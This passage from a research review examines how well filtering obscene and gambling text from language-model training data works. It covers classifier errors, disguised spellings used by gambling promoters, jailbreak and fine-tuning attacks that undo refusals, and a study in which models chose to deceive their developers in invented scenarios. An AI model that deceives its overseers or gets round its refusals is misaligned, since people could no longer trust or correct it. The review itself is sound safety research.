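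The paper's figure of 2.6 for the actress's name relative to 您好 ("hello") is probably a ratio of how much text they take up, not of how often they appear, as the paper claims. By the paper's own method, the two should be about equally common, because their token numbers are similar ("hello" is token 188,633). The formula cited in the paper multiplies frequency by length in bytes, and the name has five characters while the greeting has two.

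In the later study, Zhang, Ren and colleagues tested the method on SmolLM, a small model whose training data is public. The estimates were off by 14% to 20% on average, and a new method reduced the error to about 6%. Neither result can be checked for GPT-4o without OpenAI's data. Nobody appears to have published a comparable count for GPT-6's tokenizer.

### The wrong category or the wrong language

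Casino advertising usually has a friendly tone. For *Detecting Online Gambling Promotions on Indonesian Twitter Using Text Mining Algorithm*, Perdana, Ardin and colleagues (2024) collected tweets such as one offering new members a 100% bonus and a guarantee against losses. A classifier trained to find hatred or insults, like the one used to filter Apertus's training data, is unlikely to give such text a high score.

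Training a classifier on the wrong kind of text can also make it flag far too many pages. Jansen, Tong and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexed by Quality*, trained classifiers on hateful and bullying tweets and ran them on a gigabyte of OSCAR, the multilingual web corpus. A fastText classifier with an F1 score of 89% on tweets marked 74.8% of the web documents as harmful, and a small transformer marked 78.7%. A developer could raise the threshold to flag fewer pages, but those still flagged would not necessarily be the obscene ones.

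Jansen and colleagues then trained fastText on adult pages from OSCAR and harmless examples from sources such as Wikipedia, emails and video subtitles. It still marked 65.4% of the sample as adult. Only the adult examples came from a web crawl, so the classifier may have learned to recognise web pages rather than adult content.

A classifier that covers the right category can still fail in another language. Some Chinese terms look harmless in translation, such as "green grass" and 老司机 ("old driver"), slang for someone who shares pornography. The gambling brand 菲律宾申博 combines the words for "Philippines" and "apply for a PhD", so a filter that translated Chinese pages into English before scoring them could misclassify its advertisements as university admissions advice.

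Methods developed for Chinese don't necessarily work in English either. Zhang, Tang and colleagues trained tokenizers with 150,000-token vocabularies on Chinese and English crawl text, and found 76,404 polluted tokens in the Chinese vocabulary but only 413 in the English one. They warned that this doesn't mean the English web is cleaner, because English gambling and pornography phrases are usually several words long and BPE keeps the words in separate tokens.

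### New names and odd spellings

Promoters also disguise words that a filter might detect. One tweet in the Indonesian collection describes a betting site as "t3rbaik" and "t3rperc4ya" ("best" and "most trusted", with digits replacing some letters). It also advertises "g4cor", from *gacor*, slang for a slot machine that pays out often.

Perdana and colleagues tried to repair such spellings by running each tweet through Google Translate into English and back. This corrected ordinary words such as "best" and "trusted" but missed the words a gambling filter needs most, such as "g4cor" and a disguised form of "maxwin", a gambling term for the largest payout. The researchers fixed some of the rest by hand, which would be impractical for a web crawl.

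Disguised spellings matter most on short pages, because a long page usually contains other clues. Another tweet has only eight words besides its links, roughly "hot slots info today, register for hot slots". If the promoter had misspelled *gacor* ("hot"), the classifier would have had little evidence except the word "slot", which could also refer to a time slot or a memory card.

Names change too, as Zhang, Tang and colleagues found when they compared the vocabulary of Chinese Common Crawl snapshots from 2021 to 2026. For each pair of consecutive years, they divided the number of tokens found in both years by the number found in either. The average ratio was 0.48 for normal content, 0.20 for adult content and 0.15 for gambling. If both years have the same number of gambling tokens, a ratio of 0.15 means that a list from one year contains only about a quarter of the next year's tokens.

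General terms such as "casino" and "lottery results" stayed in use, while the names of betting platforms appeared and disappeared. A classifier that relies on brand names will therefore go out of date quickly. Developers should test it on recent pages before using it on a new crawl, and add any pages it misses to its training data.

### Casino text on respectable sites

Some gambling text appears on websites unrelated to gambling. Promoters have hacked government and university sites in Indonesia and Thailand to insert casino links, because search engines tend to treat those sites as reliable. The inserted text is often in the HTML but invisible in a browser, so an auditor who looks only at the live page may miss it.

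Zhang, Wang and colleagues found a similar page in mC4, a multilingual version of the C4 corpus. The page came from a Chinese news site and was mostly ordinary text, with betting phrases at the beginning and end. The name of one lottery game appeared 67 times. They didn't establish how the phrases got there, and hacking is only one possibility.

As with the invented election article, a filter that can only keep or remove whole pages must either keep the advertising or remove the news with it. But some of the betting text comes first, so even a classifier that processes only the beginning could flag this page.

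### Detectors built for the task

Several research teams have built gambling or pornography detectors that score high on tests, but none of those scores measures how well the detector would work on a crawl.

*An Ensemble Model of Dual Learning for Gambling and Pornographic Websites Classification* describes a Thai detector that combines a classifier trained on web addresses with one trained on page text. It reached 96.83% accuracy on an evenly split collection of 3,000 sites. Using both address and text should help when a site disguises one of them, but on a hacked university site, the respectable address could make the combined result worse. Before using the detector on a crawl, a developer would need to test it on individual pages, with harmless pages as common as they are on the web.

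Perdana and colleagues labelled 6,038 Indonesian tweets, about 28% of which promoted gambling. Their best detector weighted words more heavily if they were common in a tweet but rare in the others, then used a random forest to classify the tweet from those weights. It had a precision of 96.6% and a recall of 95.8%, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 1.3% of the harmless tweets. If 1% of the pages in a crawl promoted gambling and the error rates stayed the same, precision would drop to about 42%.

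The error rates would probably be different on a web crawl, though. The researchers found their tweets by searching for "slot", *gacor* and two words for profit. Many harmless tweets therefore used the same vocabulary as the advertisements, which made them harder to classify than most web pages. But the search missed promotions that disguised or avoided all four words, so recall on a crawl could be much lower. A developer would need to add randomly chosen web pages and gambling pages found without those keywords.

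An older approach reverses the usual perplexity test for quality. Jansen and colleagues trained a simple language model only on adult pages, so a page that the model predicts well, and that therefore has low perplexity, is probably adult content. They marked every page with a perplexity below 13.51. The method took about 50 seconds per gigabyte and scored 99% on their test. It marked only 1% of the OSCAR sample, which seemed much more realistic than 75%.

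The results on individual files were less encouraging. The model found all 28 pages that OSCAR had labelled as adult in a file that had supplied training pages, but only 4 of 31 in a file that had not. In the second file, it also flagged 1,225 pages that had no adult label. Jansen and colleagues took these to be newly discovered harmful pages but did not report checking them by hand.

All the adult pages in the validation set had a perplexity of 4.22 or less, which is extremely low for text that a model has never seen. They may have been near copies of the training pages, since pornography sites reuse templates. The harmless test pages were also easy to tell apart from adult pages, because they came from sources other than a web crawl. To be useful, the method would need training pages from many more sites, a test on sites that the model hadn't seen, and people to check the pages it flags.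 Gambling would need its own model, and so would each language.

### How one corpus passes its misses to the next

Developers often start from a corpus that someone else has already filtered. This saves work, but they inherit whatever the first filter missed. For example, the Mangosteen team found gambling pages in FineWeb2. Zhang, Tang and colleagues found another example in CulturaX, a cleaned combination of mC4 and OSCAR.

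| Chinese part of the corpus | Adult content | Gambling |
|---|---|---|
| OSCAR | 76.10% | 0.56% |
| mC4 | 0.31% | 23.17% |
| CulturaX, made from both | 0.15% | 2.45% |

These are shares of tokens with at least three Chinese characters, not shares of pages. Most everyday Chinese words are shorter than that, so the figures exaggerate how much of each corpus consists of repeated slogans. The paper mistakenly treats the share of these tokens as a share of all text when it describes 68.72% of the Chinese text in a 2026 Common Crawl snapshot as adult content. The figures are still useful for comparing corpora.

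mC4 extends C4's cleaning rules to other languages. Those rules included a list of obscene words, which could explain why mC4 has so little adult content and so much gambling. CulturaX was also filtered by web address and has far less of both, but it has about 16 times as much gambling as adult content. A blocklist like UT1 would be expected to produce this imbalance because its gambling section is short. Of the polluted tokens in CulturaX, 69.2% also occur in mC4.

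The pages that get through scored below the filter's threshold, so running the same filter again doesn't remove them. A different classifier helps only if it makes different mistakes, and classifiers often make similar ones because their developers use the same blocklists and public training data. MAP-CC and SkyPile, two Chinese corpora from different developers, each contain more than half of the other's polluted tokens.

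A new classifier can also repeat an earlier filter's mistakes if the developer uses the filtered corpus as a source of harmless training examples. Any casino pages left in the corpus get the label "harmless", and the new classifier learns to keep similar pages. The developer should first search the corpus for gambling pages with a different tool and have people check the results.

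## Does removing this text make the language model safer?

Filtering could make a model safer in three ways. The model may produce obscene or gambling text less often when nobody has asked for it. It may get better at recognising such text, which matters if a forum uses it to moderate posts. Or it may become more likely, after post-training, to refuse requests for it. In the published experiments, filtering reduced unwanted output but weakened recognition, and the evidence on refusals is mixed.

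Nearly all the experiments on text removed toxic content in general, which usually includes insults and threats as well as profanity and sexually explicit text. They provide some evidence about the effect of removing obscene content, but little about removing gambling content.

### Unwanted output

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 language models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on different selections of text. To study toxicity, they scored the pages of C4 with Perspective API and removed those that scored above a threshold, testing five thresholds in all. The copy of C4 they used was made without Shutterstock's word list, so it probably contained more obscene pages than the published corpus.

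They then gave each model opening lines to continue and used Perspective again to detect toxic continuations. To test recognition, they fine-tuned each model on labelled examples of abuse and measured how well it classified new ones. The table shows changes relative to the model trained on the whole corpus.

| Filter | Data kept | Toxic output | Recognising toxicity | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
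| Threshold 0.95 | 97.7% | 0% | −0.7% | +0.2% |
| Threshold 0.9 | 94.9% | −9% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| Threshold 0.7 | 85.8% | −24% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| Threshold 0.5 | 75.8% | −35% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Threshold 0.3 | 60.8% | −52% | −5.2% | −2.7% |
| Shutterstock's word list | 78.6% | −26% | −1.8% | – |
| Reverse filter (removes the least toxic pages) | 92.2% | +16% | +1.4% | +1.7% |

The strictest filter halved toxic output but removed 39% of the data. Removing only the most toxic 2.3% made no difference on average, presumably because mildly toxic text is spread over many more pages. If sexual text is distributed the same way, a filter that catches only hard-core pornography may hardly change what the model writes. But these scores combine all kinds of toxicity, so they can't show whether this is true of sexual text.

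The strictest filter reduced toxic continuations proportionally more when the opening lines were harmless. The toxicity score fell from 41.8 to 19.8, compared with 84.6 to 55.0 when the opening was toxic. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) had reported a similar result for a model trained further to make it less toxic. The model's unprompted text became less toxic, but some prompts could still make it produce toxic text.

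Using Perspective both to choose which pages to remove and to score the model's output weakens the experiment. If Perspective misses a sex scene written in polite words, the filter keeps the page and the test doesn't count similar output as toxic. The true reduction in obscene output could therefore be smaller than the table shows.

Longpre and colleagues also found that using a quality filter to remove the lowest-quality pages from C4 raised toxic output by 7% to 11%. Part of the reason may be that well-written text is often explicit. In the Pile, a corpus built from 22 sources, books scored high on quality and had the most sexual content of any type of text. But removing the highest-quality pages also raised toxic output, by about 10%, so this can't be the whole explanation. Luccioni and Viviano found that most pornographic pages are badly written, which is still a reason to expect quality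 filters to remove them, but a model trained on the remaining text won't necessarily be less toxic.

Any filter also shrinks the corpus, which could affect a model by itself. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) describes a control for this, using a small corpus in which 3.39% of the sentences were toxic or hateful. Removing them all made the model significantly less biased and slightly worse at other tasks. Removing the same number of harmless sentences hurt performance just as much but reduced bias less, so at least part of the reduction in bias came from removing toxic text specifically. The study did not measure how often the model wrote something obscene.

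### Recognising harmful text

In Longpre and colleagues' experiment, every filter that removed toxic pages also made the model worse at recognising toxicity. The drop was small except at the strictest threshold, where it varied by test. There, the score fell from 91.2 to 89.4 on a test of whether text was offensive, and from 84.2 to 75.6 on the hardest test, which used examples designed to be difficult for classifiers. A filtered model might therefore recognise an ordinary casino advertisement but miss one with disguised wording. However, the score hardly fell on ToxiGen, a test of implicit hate speech, and nobody has run this experiment with gambling text.

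These losses remained even though each model had been fine-tuned for the task, so post-training may not fully replace what a model would have learned from the removed pages. The reverse filter gave the best recognition scores but also the most toxic output, a trade-off that could suit a moderation tool.

WangchanLION-v3's low safety score, which the Thai corpus produced, measures recognition too, but no comparison has traced it to the filters.

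Training a model not to write obscene text may be harder if the model can't recognise it. The best-known argument against filtering starts from this possibility.

### Adding toxic text on purpose

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues trained language models with about a billion parameters on C4 plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with a lot of abusive content. They kept the amount of C4 constant and varied the share of 4chan text from 0% to 25%. The largest mixture had 25.7 billion tokens. They trained two models on each mixture to reduce the effect of any one unusual run.

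They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic: putting an instruction in the prompt; supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers; direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains it on pairs of better and worse answers; and steering, which changes the model's internal activity while it writes. They used Perspective to rate the output from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts.

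| Treatment | ToxiGen, no 4chan | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, no 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |

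The model trained on 4chan was at first more toxic than the model trained without it, but it was less toxic after every treatment. The difference was small after supervised fine-tuning and large after DPO. Both are standard post-training methods, so a developer who judged the corpus by the untreated model would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

Most of this evidence is about unwanted output after treatment, not about refusing requests. Li and colleagues tested refusals on 200 harmful requests, using an automated attack that searches for wording that makes a model comply. Without steering, the attack succeeded 80% of the time on the model trained only on C4 and 82% of the time on the one trained with 4chan. With strong steering, those rates fell to 46% and 38.5%. The difference between the two steered models is only 15 requests, which could easily be chance.

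### Why toxic text might help

The proposed explanation is that a model needs enough examples of toxicity to represent it clearly. A concept often corresponds to a direction, which is a pattern across many of the model's internal numbers. Steering finds the direction that separates toxic from harmless text and shifts the model's activity away from the toxic side.

A model has more concepts than it has dimensions to store them in, so some directions overlap. Li and colleagues measure this by a concept's entanglement, which is its largest overlap with any other concept:

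entanglement of concept i = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all other concepts j

Here vᵢ and vⱼ are the concepts' directions, each scaled to length 1. The result is 0 if concept i's direction is perpendicular to all the others and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them. If the directions for toxicity and medicine have an overlap of 0.8, moving the model 10 units away from toxicity also moves it 8 units away from medicine. With an overlap of 0.3, the same change would move the model only 3 units away from medicine, so a developer could steer much harder without damaging its medical answers.

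To test whether more data reduces entanglement, they trained tiny models with 12 features and only four dimensions. With N features in M dimensions, average entanglement can't be lower than

√((N − M) / ((N − 1)M))

which is 0.43 in this case. In practice, the common features averaged about 0.8. A rare feature started out more entangled than that, but its entanglement fell towards the average as the training data included more of it.

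The evidence from the real language models is less direct. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity to see how well it separated toxic from harmless text. The model trained with 25% 4chan did better by about 0.9 percentage points on average. The difference was larger in the parts of the model that did best, and steering uses only the best 30 of 384 parts. This result fits the explanation, but the test doesn't directly measure whether toxicity was less entangled with other concepts.

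The comparison is less favourable to the 4chan model when loss on ordinary text is considered. Strong steering raised this loss from 2.62 to 3.23 for the model trained with 10% 4chan, but only from 2.60 to 2.88 for the one without. A fairer comparison is between models with similar losses. With medium steering, the 4chan model had a loss of 2.85 and scored 8.2 on ToxiGen, well below the other model's 19.8 with strong steering. On RealToxicityPrompts it scored 14.3, slightly worse than the other model's 13.3.

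With steering, toxicity was lowest when 4chan text made up 10% of the training data, and it rose again at higher shares. Because the best share may differ for larger models, Li and colleagues advise developers to find it by experiment.

Their result is not a good reason to leave pornography in a corpus. The forum posts were mostly useful as examples of abuse, and Mendu and colleagues estimate that about 0.5% of pages even in the "clean" C4 contain sexual text. A model may already learn a clear concept of sex from that text and from health pages. If so, extra pornography might make the model produce more unwanted output without making that output easier to correct.

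### A few unsafe examples in fine-tuning

In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) seem to have found the opposite, that even a tiny share of unsafe text makes models less safe, but they added the text during fine-tuning, not pre-training. They fine-tuned each of three existing models on 10,000 harmless chats, with or without 66 to 97 unsafe examples, many of which showed a model complying with a harmful request. They then used GPT-4o to judge the models' responses to harmful prompts.

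| Model | ToxicChat | XSTest | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 4.7% → 9.3% | 62% → 74% | 33.3% → 38.7% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 11.3% → 17.3% | 52% → 68% | 47.3% → 52.7% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 32.0% → 40.7% | 62% → 86% | 56.0% → 60.0% |

Each cell shows the share of seriously unsafe responses, first without and then with the unsafe examples. All nine comparisons differ in the same direction, which is fairly convincing, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The XSTest figures appear to come from only 10 prompts, each answered five times.

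A further test by Jiao and colleagues shows how noisy the results are. They took the JailbreakBench training set, removed the 30 examples that one detection method rated most suspicious, and retrained the 8-billion-parameter model. The method was very accurate on this set, so nearly all 30 must have been unsafe, yet the share of unsafe responses rose from 60% to 74%.

*DATE-LM* is therefore stronger evidence for cleaning post-training data than for filtering a crawl, because an example of a chatbot obeying a harmful request directly trains a model to comply with such requests, which an erotic story on a web page doesn't do.

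It is hard to tell from commercial models whether filtering makes a model safer. Reflection AI, for example, filtered sexual text from Beam's pre-training corpus, but it also trained a separate safety model and used it as one of two teachers for the final version. If Beam reliably refuses to write pornography, that may be due to the safety teacher rather than the filter.

### Evidence from image models

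The closest experiment on sexual content in pre-training uses images. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained versions of the same 1.2-billion-parameter image generator on datasets with different shares of unsafe images. They tested each version with 1,000 ordinary prompts and 9,000 written to produce unsafe images.

| Unsafe training images | Unsafe output, ordinary prompts | Unsafe output, adversarial prompts | Unsafe output, all prompts |
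|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.2% | 18.3% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% | 0.9% | 22.8% | 20.6% |
| 5% | 1.0% | 28.2% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 0.5% | 29.2% | 26.4% |

Unsafe training images had no measurable effect on the output from ordinary prompts. They mattered only when someone was trying to get an unsafe picture, and sexual content and nudity were the most sensitive of the nine categories. Removing the unsafe images didn't noticeably reduce image quality.

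The share of unsafe images in the training data mattered more than their number. With the same 96,000 unsafe images, a model trained on 1 million images produced 26.2% unsafe output, and one trained on 7.94 million produced 20.6%. When Friedrich and colleagues kept the share at 1.2%, training on 1 million images gave about the same result as training on the full 7.94 million.

Filtering never brought unsafe output close to zero. Removing every image that any of four classifiers flagged as unsafe still left the rate at 13.6%. With real web photographs instead of the computer-generated images used in the main experiment, the rate after filtering was 23.1%. A suspected reason is that the generator can build an unsafe picture from parts it learned in safe ones.

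Later training also undid some of the benefit. Fine-tuning the fully filtered model on attractive images that all four classifiers had labelled safe raised its unsafe output from 16.6% to 25.3%. The other models got worse too, so the filtered one was still the safest, but the gap between it and the 9.6% model narrowed from 9.8 points to 6.9. Better image quality may have made unsafe pictures more realistic and easier to detect.

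How people use released models also provides some evidence. Stability AI filtered adult images from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, but appears to have included them again for a later model, SDXL. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) found that Civitai, a site where people share models and images, had less sexual content for version 2 than for the versions before and after it. The study notes that changes in the models' design or in users' preferences could also explain this.

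The general pattern probably carries over to text better than the numbers do. A language model could also combine harmless material, such as anatomy from medical pages and romance from novels, into an explicit scene. The minimum rate of unsafe output may even be higher for text, because ordinary writing discusses sex far more openly than ordinary photographs show it.

The image generator study's finding of no effect on ordinary prompts is less likely to hold for language models. Longpre and colleagues' unfiltered language model often continued harmless prompts with toxic text, and filtering reduced this. The image generator also hadn't been trained to refuse requests, so the study can't show how pre-training filters affect a chatbot that has been.

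### Knowledge and tendencies

Filtering has worked much better against dangerous scientific knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents on biology that could help someone make a biological weapon, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the remaining text. The filtered models did much worse on questions about such biology and no worse on unrelated subjects. The missing knowledge was still hard to restore after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the removed kind of material, whereas safeguards added after pre-training usually fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning.

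O'Brien and colleagues speculate that toxicity filters have done less well because they target tendencies rather than knowledge. In their view, knowledge of how to modify a virus is precise and comes from a few documents, so a model that hasn't read them can't easily work it out. They suggest that a model can pick up a tendency, such as being rude or complying with harmful requests, from almost anywhere, because it needs no precise knowledge. When they tested filtered models from an earlier project, *Safety Pretraining*, filtering didn't consistently protect against fine-tuning attacks.

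The distinction isn't absolute, because filtering can also change a tendency, at least before post-training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) removed most discussion of AI from the training data of a model of the same size, 6.9 billion parameters. In invented scenarios, the model chose harmful actions, such as deceiving its developers, 31% of the time, compared with 45% without the filtering.

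Adding good examples worked better than filtering. When Tice and colleagues instead added made-up documents about well-behaved AI systems, equal to about 1% of the training data, the rate fell to 9%. They also trained a model on extra stories about badly behaved AI systems. This model behaved worse than the unfiltered one before post-training but better afterwards, much as Li and colleagues had found for toxicity.

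*Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) reports that later training weakened a model's refusals less when safety text, rather than the same amount of ordinary web text, was added near the end of pre-training. This is evidence that pre-training can affect refusals, but not that deleting pages is the best way to do it.

Explicit writing seems to depend mostly on a model's tendencies rather than its knowledge. A model does need to know slang and the conventions of the genre to write convincing pornography, and removing erotic stories should weaken its grasp of both. But the basic facts about sex are in health pages and ordinary novels. Copying *Deep Ignorance*, whose filters were designed to remove too much rather than too little, would mean deleting those too, which would be a poor tradeoff for most chatbots.

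A filtered model's ignorance of pornography is also easy to reverse. O'Brien and colleagues argue that good training data on dangerous biology is expensive and hard to get, which protects a filtered model. The dataset they used, together with related material, had cost more than $200,000 to make. In contrast, anyone can collect erotic stories for free. A filter may well make an open-weight model worse at explicit writing at release, but a determined user could probably restore the ability within days.

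Gambling promotion involves both a tendency and knowledge. The tendency is a persuasive style, which a model can learn from advertisements for anything. If it has read "Claim your free trial today", it can write "Claim your free spins today". But a model that has never read the names and addresses of particular casinos can't recommend them from memory. Removing those details could therefore be beneficial, especially in countries where most gambling sites are illegal.

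Removing this text helps less if the model can search the web. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, and a model would likewise be able to use a casino's address from a search result. Betting platforms also change their names so often that many of the addresses a model learned in training will soon be out of date.

### No one has tested gambling text

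No published experiment appears to have trained language models with and without gambling text while keeping everything else the same. The Thai team came closest, but they added their gambling, obscenity and personal-data filters at the same time. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025) studies how models place bets. It reports that Google's Gemma bet more when researchers strengthened a direction inside the model and less when they removed it, but this doesn't show whether casino pages in the training data contributed to that behavior.

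A small experiment would be affordable. Each of Li and colleagues' models took less than 12 hours to train on 16 H100 chips, or at most 192 GPU-hours. Training two models with gambling pages and two without would therefore take under 800 GPU-hours. Researchers could then measure all three kinds of safety:

- **Unwanted output:** how often the model mentions a casino when someone asks for ways to earn extra money.
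- **Recognition:** whether it can tell a bookmaker's disguised advertisement from a news report.
- **Refusals:** whether, after identical post-training, it refuses to help a 15-year-old open a betting account.

A third pair of models, trained without either casino pages or harmless writing about gambling, would show what wrongful removal costs.

### What the filter's two errors are likely to do

Pages that the filter misses should mainly affect how much unwanted output the model produces. The image experiment suggests that removing the last few may matter most. Reducing the unsafe share of the training data from 9.6% to 5% lowered unsafe output by less than one percentage point, but reducing it from 1.2% to zero lowered it by four points. If text behaves the same way, a filter that catches half the pornography in a heavily contaminated corpus will achieve much less than half of the possible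 reduction in unsafe output.

Longpre and colleagues' results are a reason for caution about that prediction. Removing the most toxic 2.3% of C4 did not reduce toxic output, even though the image experiment found a clear effect from removing 1.2% of images. Perhaps a model learns toxic language from so many mildly toxic pages that removing the most extreme ones makes little difference. In that case, a single erotic story or casino page that gets past the classifier is not a concern on its own.

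A model can memorise pages that are repeated in its training data. Zhang and colleagues suspected that GPT-4o had learned to associate gambling slogans with one another because they appeared together so often in its pre-training text. If they are right, casino spam that the content filter misses could make a model write slogans that nobody asked for. Deduplication would help even where the filter fails.

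Pages the filter misses matter less for refusals, since post-training can teach a model to decline requests for text it knows how to write. Li and colleagues' results suggest that some toxic text in pre-training may even help. But their best result came from a corpus with 10% toxic text, and relying on a filter's mistakes is a poor way to set that proportion.

Removing harmless pages by mistake is more likely to weaken a model's ability to recognize harmful content than removing harmful pages is. For example, an article that explains how a casino's bonus terms trap players quotes the advertising and says what is wrong with it. Removing the article takes that explanation out of the training data without removing any promotion of gambling. None of the toxicity experiments separated such pages from abusive ones, so it is unclear how much of the lost recognition came from removing each kind.

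The same loss could make a chatbot worse at detecting that a user has a gambling problem. A developer can add example conversations with problem gamblers in post-training, but would first have to know about this weakness.

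## Is deleting pages better than marking or rewriting them?

Instead of deleting a page that a classifier has flagged, a developer can tag it, so that the model learns to tell such text apart and can later be steered away from it. They can also rewrite the page to explain the harm, hide only the offending words during training, or publish the classifier's score and let each user of the corpus decide whether to keep the page. All of these keep text that deletion would lose, but most take more computing. Researchers have tested them on harmful text in general or on medicine, but not on gambling.

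### Tagging a page

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, used both tags and rewriting. They had GPT-4o-mini grade a sample of web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe). Two cheaper models then graded the whole corpus, and each page got the higher of their two grades. On held-out pages, this pair found 95% of those GPT-4o-mini had graded 1 or above and 75% of those graded 3 or above, compared with 3% and 9% for a profanity checker. The grading rules give non-graphic sexual content a 3 but don't mention gambling, so a politely worded casino page could easily get a 0 or a 1.

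Tagging then works in four steps:

1. The developer reserves a special token that occurs nowhere in ordinary text.
2. A program inserts this tag at random points in each flagged page, filling about 5% of the positions.
3. The model trains on the page as usual, and so learns to expect the tag in unsafe text and nowhere else.
4. When the model writes, a method called Safe Beam Search compares several possible continuations. It drops the half that are most likely to have a tag next, then keeps the most probable of the rest.

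In this invented example, someone has asked for ways to earn extra money.

| Continuation | Probability of the text | Chance that a tag comes next | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Claim a casino bonus" | 0.020 | 5% | Dropped |
| "Teach evening classes" | 0.015 | 0.1% | Kept |
| "Bet on tonight's match" | 0.010 | 4% | Dropped |
| "Sell old furniture" | 0.008 | 0.1% | Kept |

The search always drops half of the continuations, so if all four were casino offers, it would still keep two. Anyone who runs the model on their own computer can also switch the search off.

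Tags have another weakness, which Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, explain with a formula. If *f* is the kind of text, such as ordinary or explicit, then a model that has to guess *f* from the context predicts the next token with probability

p(next | context) = Σ p(next | context, f) × p(f | context), summed over all kinds f

Suppose a certain explicit word has a probability of 0.2 in explicit text and 0.001 in ordinary text. If the context suggests only a 1% chance of explicit text, the word's probability is about 0.003. A few suggestive sentences from the user might raise that chance to 50%, which would raise the word's probability to about 0.1. If the developer can fix *f* as "ordinary", the word's probability stays at 0.001 whatever the user types.

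Castillo and colleagues therefore built a 3-billion-parameter model with a separate input for such labels, which the text can't change. Its 844 labels come from patterns another model had learned, so the developer doesn't have to choose a few categories before training. The model withstood adversarial prompts that defeated other steering methods on comparable models. A developer would still need to check that some combination of labels separates casino advertising from a helpline's advice.

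### Rewriting a page

Maini and colleagues had a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, rewrite each page graded 1 to 3 in a randomly chosen style, such as a podcast, a textbook chapter or a conversation between a parent and child. They told it to keep the ideas, explain why they were sensitive, and make every sentence safe even out of context. Pages graded 4 or 5 became dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and explains why. The model then turned those dialogues into articles with a moral lesson.

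A rewriting model could turn a casino page that offers a 200% bonus into a paragraph on how bonuses attract players and why the money is hard to withdraw. A model trained on that paragraph would learn more than it would from the advertisement, provided the rewrite stated the bonus terms correctly.

Rewriting can also lose facts. One page describes a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. In the published part of the rewrite, a child asks a parent about an old picture, and neither mentions the town or the year. Rewrites made with early versions of the instructions left out even more.

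In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) kept the pages and added comments instead. A language model wrote the comments, which averaged 53 tokens and reflected in the first person on what the page said and which values it raised. The researchers inserted them into all pages graded 3 or above and into a similar amount of harmless text. They prevented each comment from influencing the rest of its page, so the model being trained still learned the original text as written.

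The resulting 3-billion-parameter models resisted jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's refusals) better than a model trained on unchanged text and one trained without the flagged pages. But much of this resistance depended on the kind of post-training. For the version trained on the comments throughout training and again near the end, jailbreaks succeeded 12% of the time after post-training in the same voice as the comments, and 39% after ordinary post-training.

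Writing comments also takes a lot of compute. Grading 1.15 trillion tokens took about 579 GPU-hours, and a developer who only wants to delete pages can stop there. Writing comments for 51.4 million pages took another 13,012 GPU-hours, about twice the 6,300 needed to train the model. The proportion would be smaller for a large commercial model, because training compute rises with the model's size and the compute for comments doesn't.

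### What deletion achieved alone

Maini and colleagues measured attack success, the share of harmful requests with which a model complies, for models with 1.7 billion parameters. Right after pre-training, the rate was 44% for a model trained on ordinary web text and 11% for one trained with their full method. They describe both rates as near zero after post-training with refusal examples, but they also write that the ordinary model's rate later nearly quadrupled, which would mean it was about 10% before the increase.

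They then fine-tuned the models on harmless school maths problems, much as a company might adapt a model for its own use. The ordinary model's rate rose to 38.8%, while the full method's stayed at about 8%. To find out which parts of the method mattered, they added them one at a time:

| Pre-training text | Attack success after maths fine-tuning | Average on general tests |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% | 42.8% |
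| Only pages graded 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| + rewritten pages | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| + refusal dialogues | 25.1% | – |
| + moral lessons | 20.0% | 42.9% |
| + tags and Safe Beam Search | about 8% | – |

Deletion alone made the model slightly less safe than no filter. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never seen unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. Li and colleagues gave a similar explanation for their 4chan results. The tags also had to be there from pre-training. When the team added them only during post-training, attack success after the maths fine-tuning was about 30%.

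This is weaker evidence against an obscenity filter than it looks, because keeping only pages graded 0 is extremely strict and removes even pages with a single "damn". Minder and colleagues graded their own corpus with a similar classifier released by Maini and colleagues, and 77.4% of pages got a 0 while only 4.7% got a 3 or above. A filter like the one in the table would therefore delete nearly a quarter of that corpus.

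Every row after the first leaves out the original harmful pages until the tags are introduced, so the comparison also isn't quite between deletion and its alternatives. The gains came from adding other text in their place, and a developer could add refusal dialogues and moral lessons to any filtered corpus. The tests covered harmful requests in general, so they don't show how much each step helped with sexual text.

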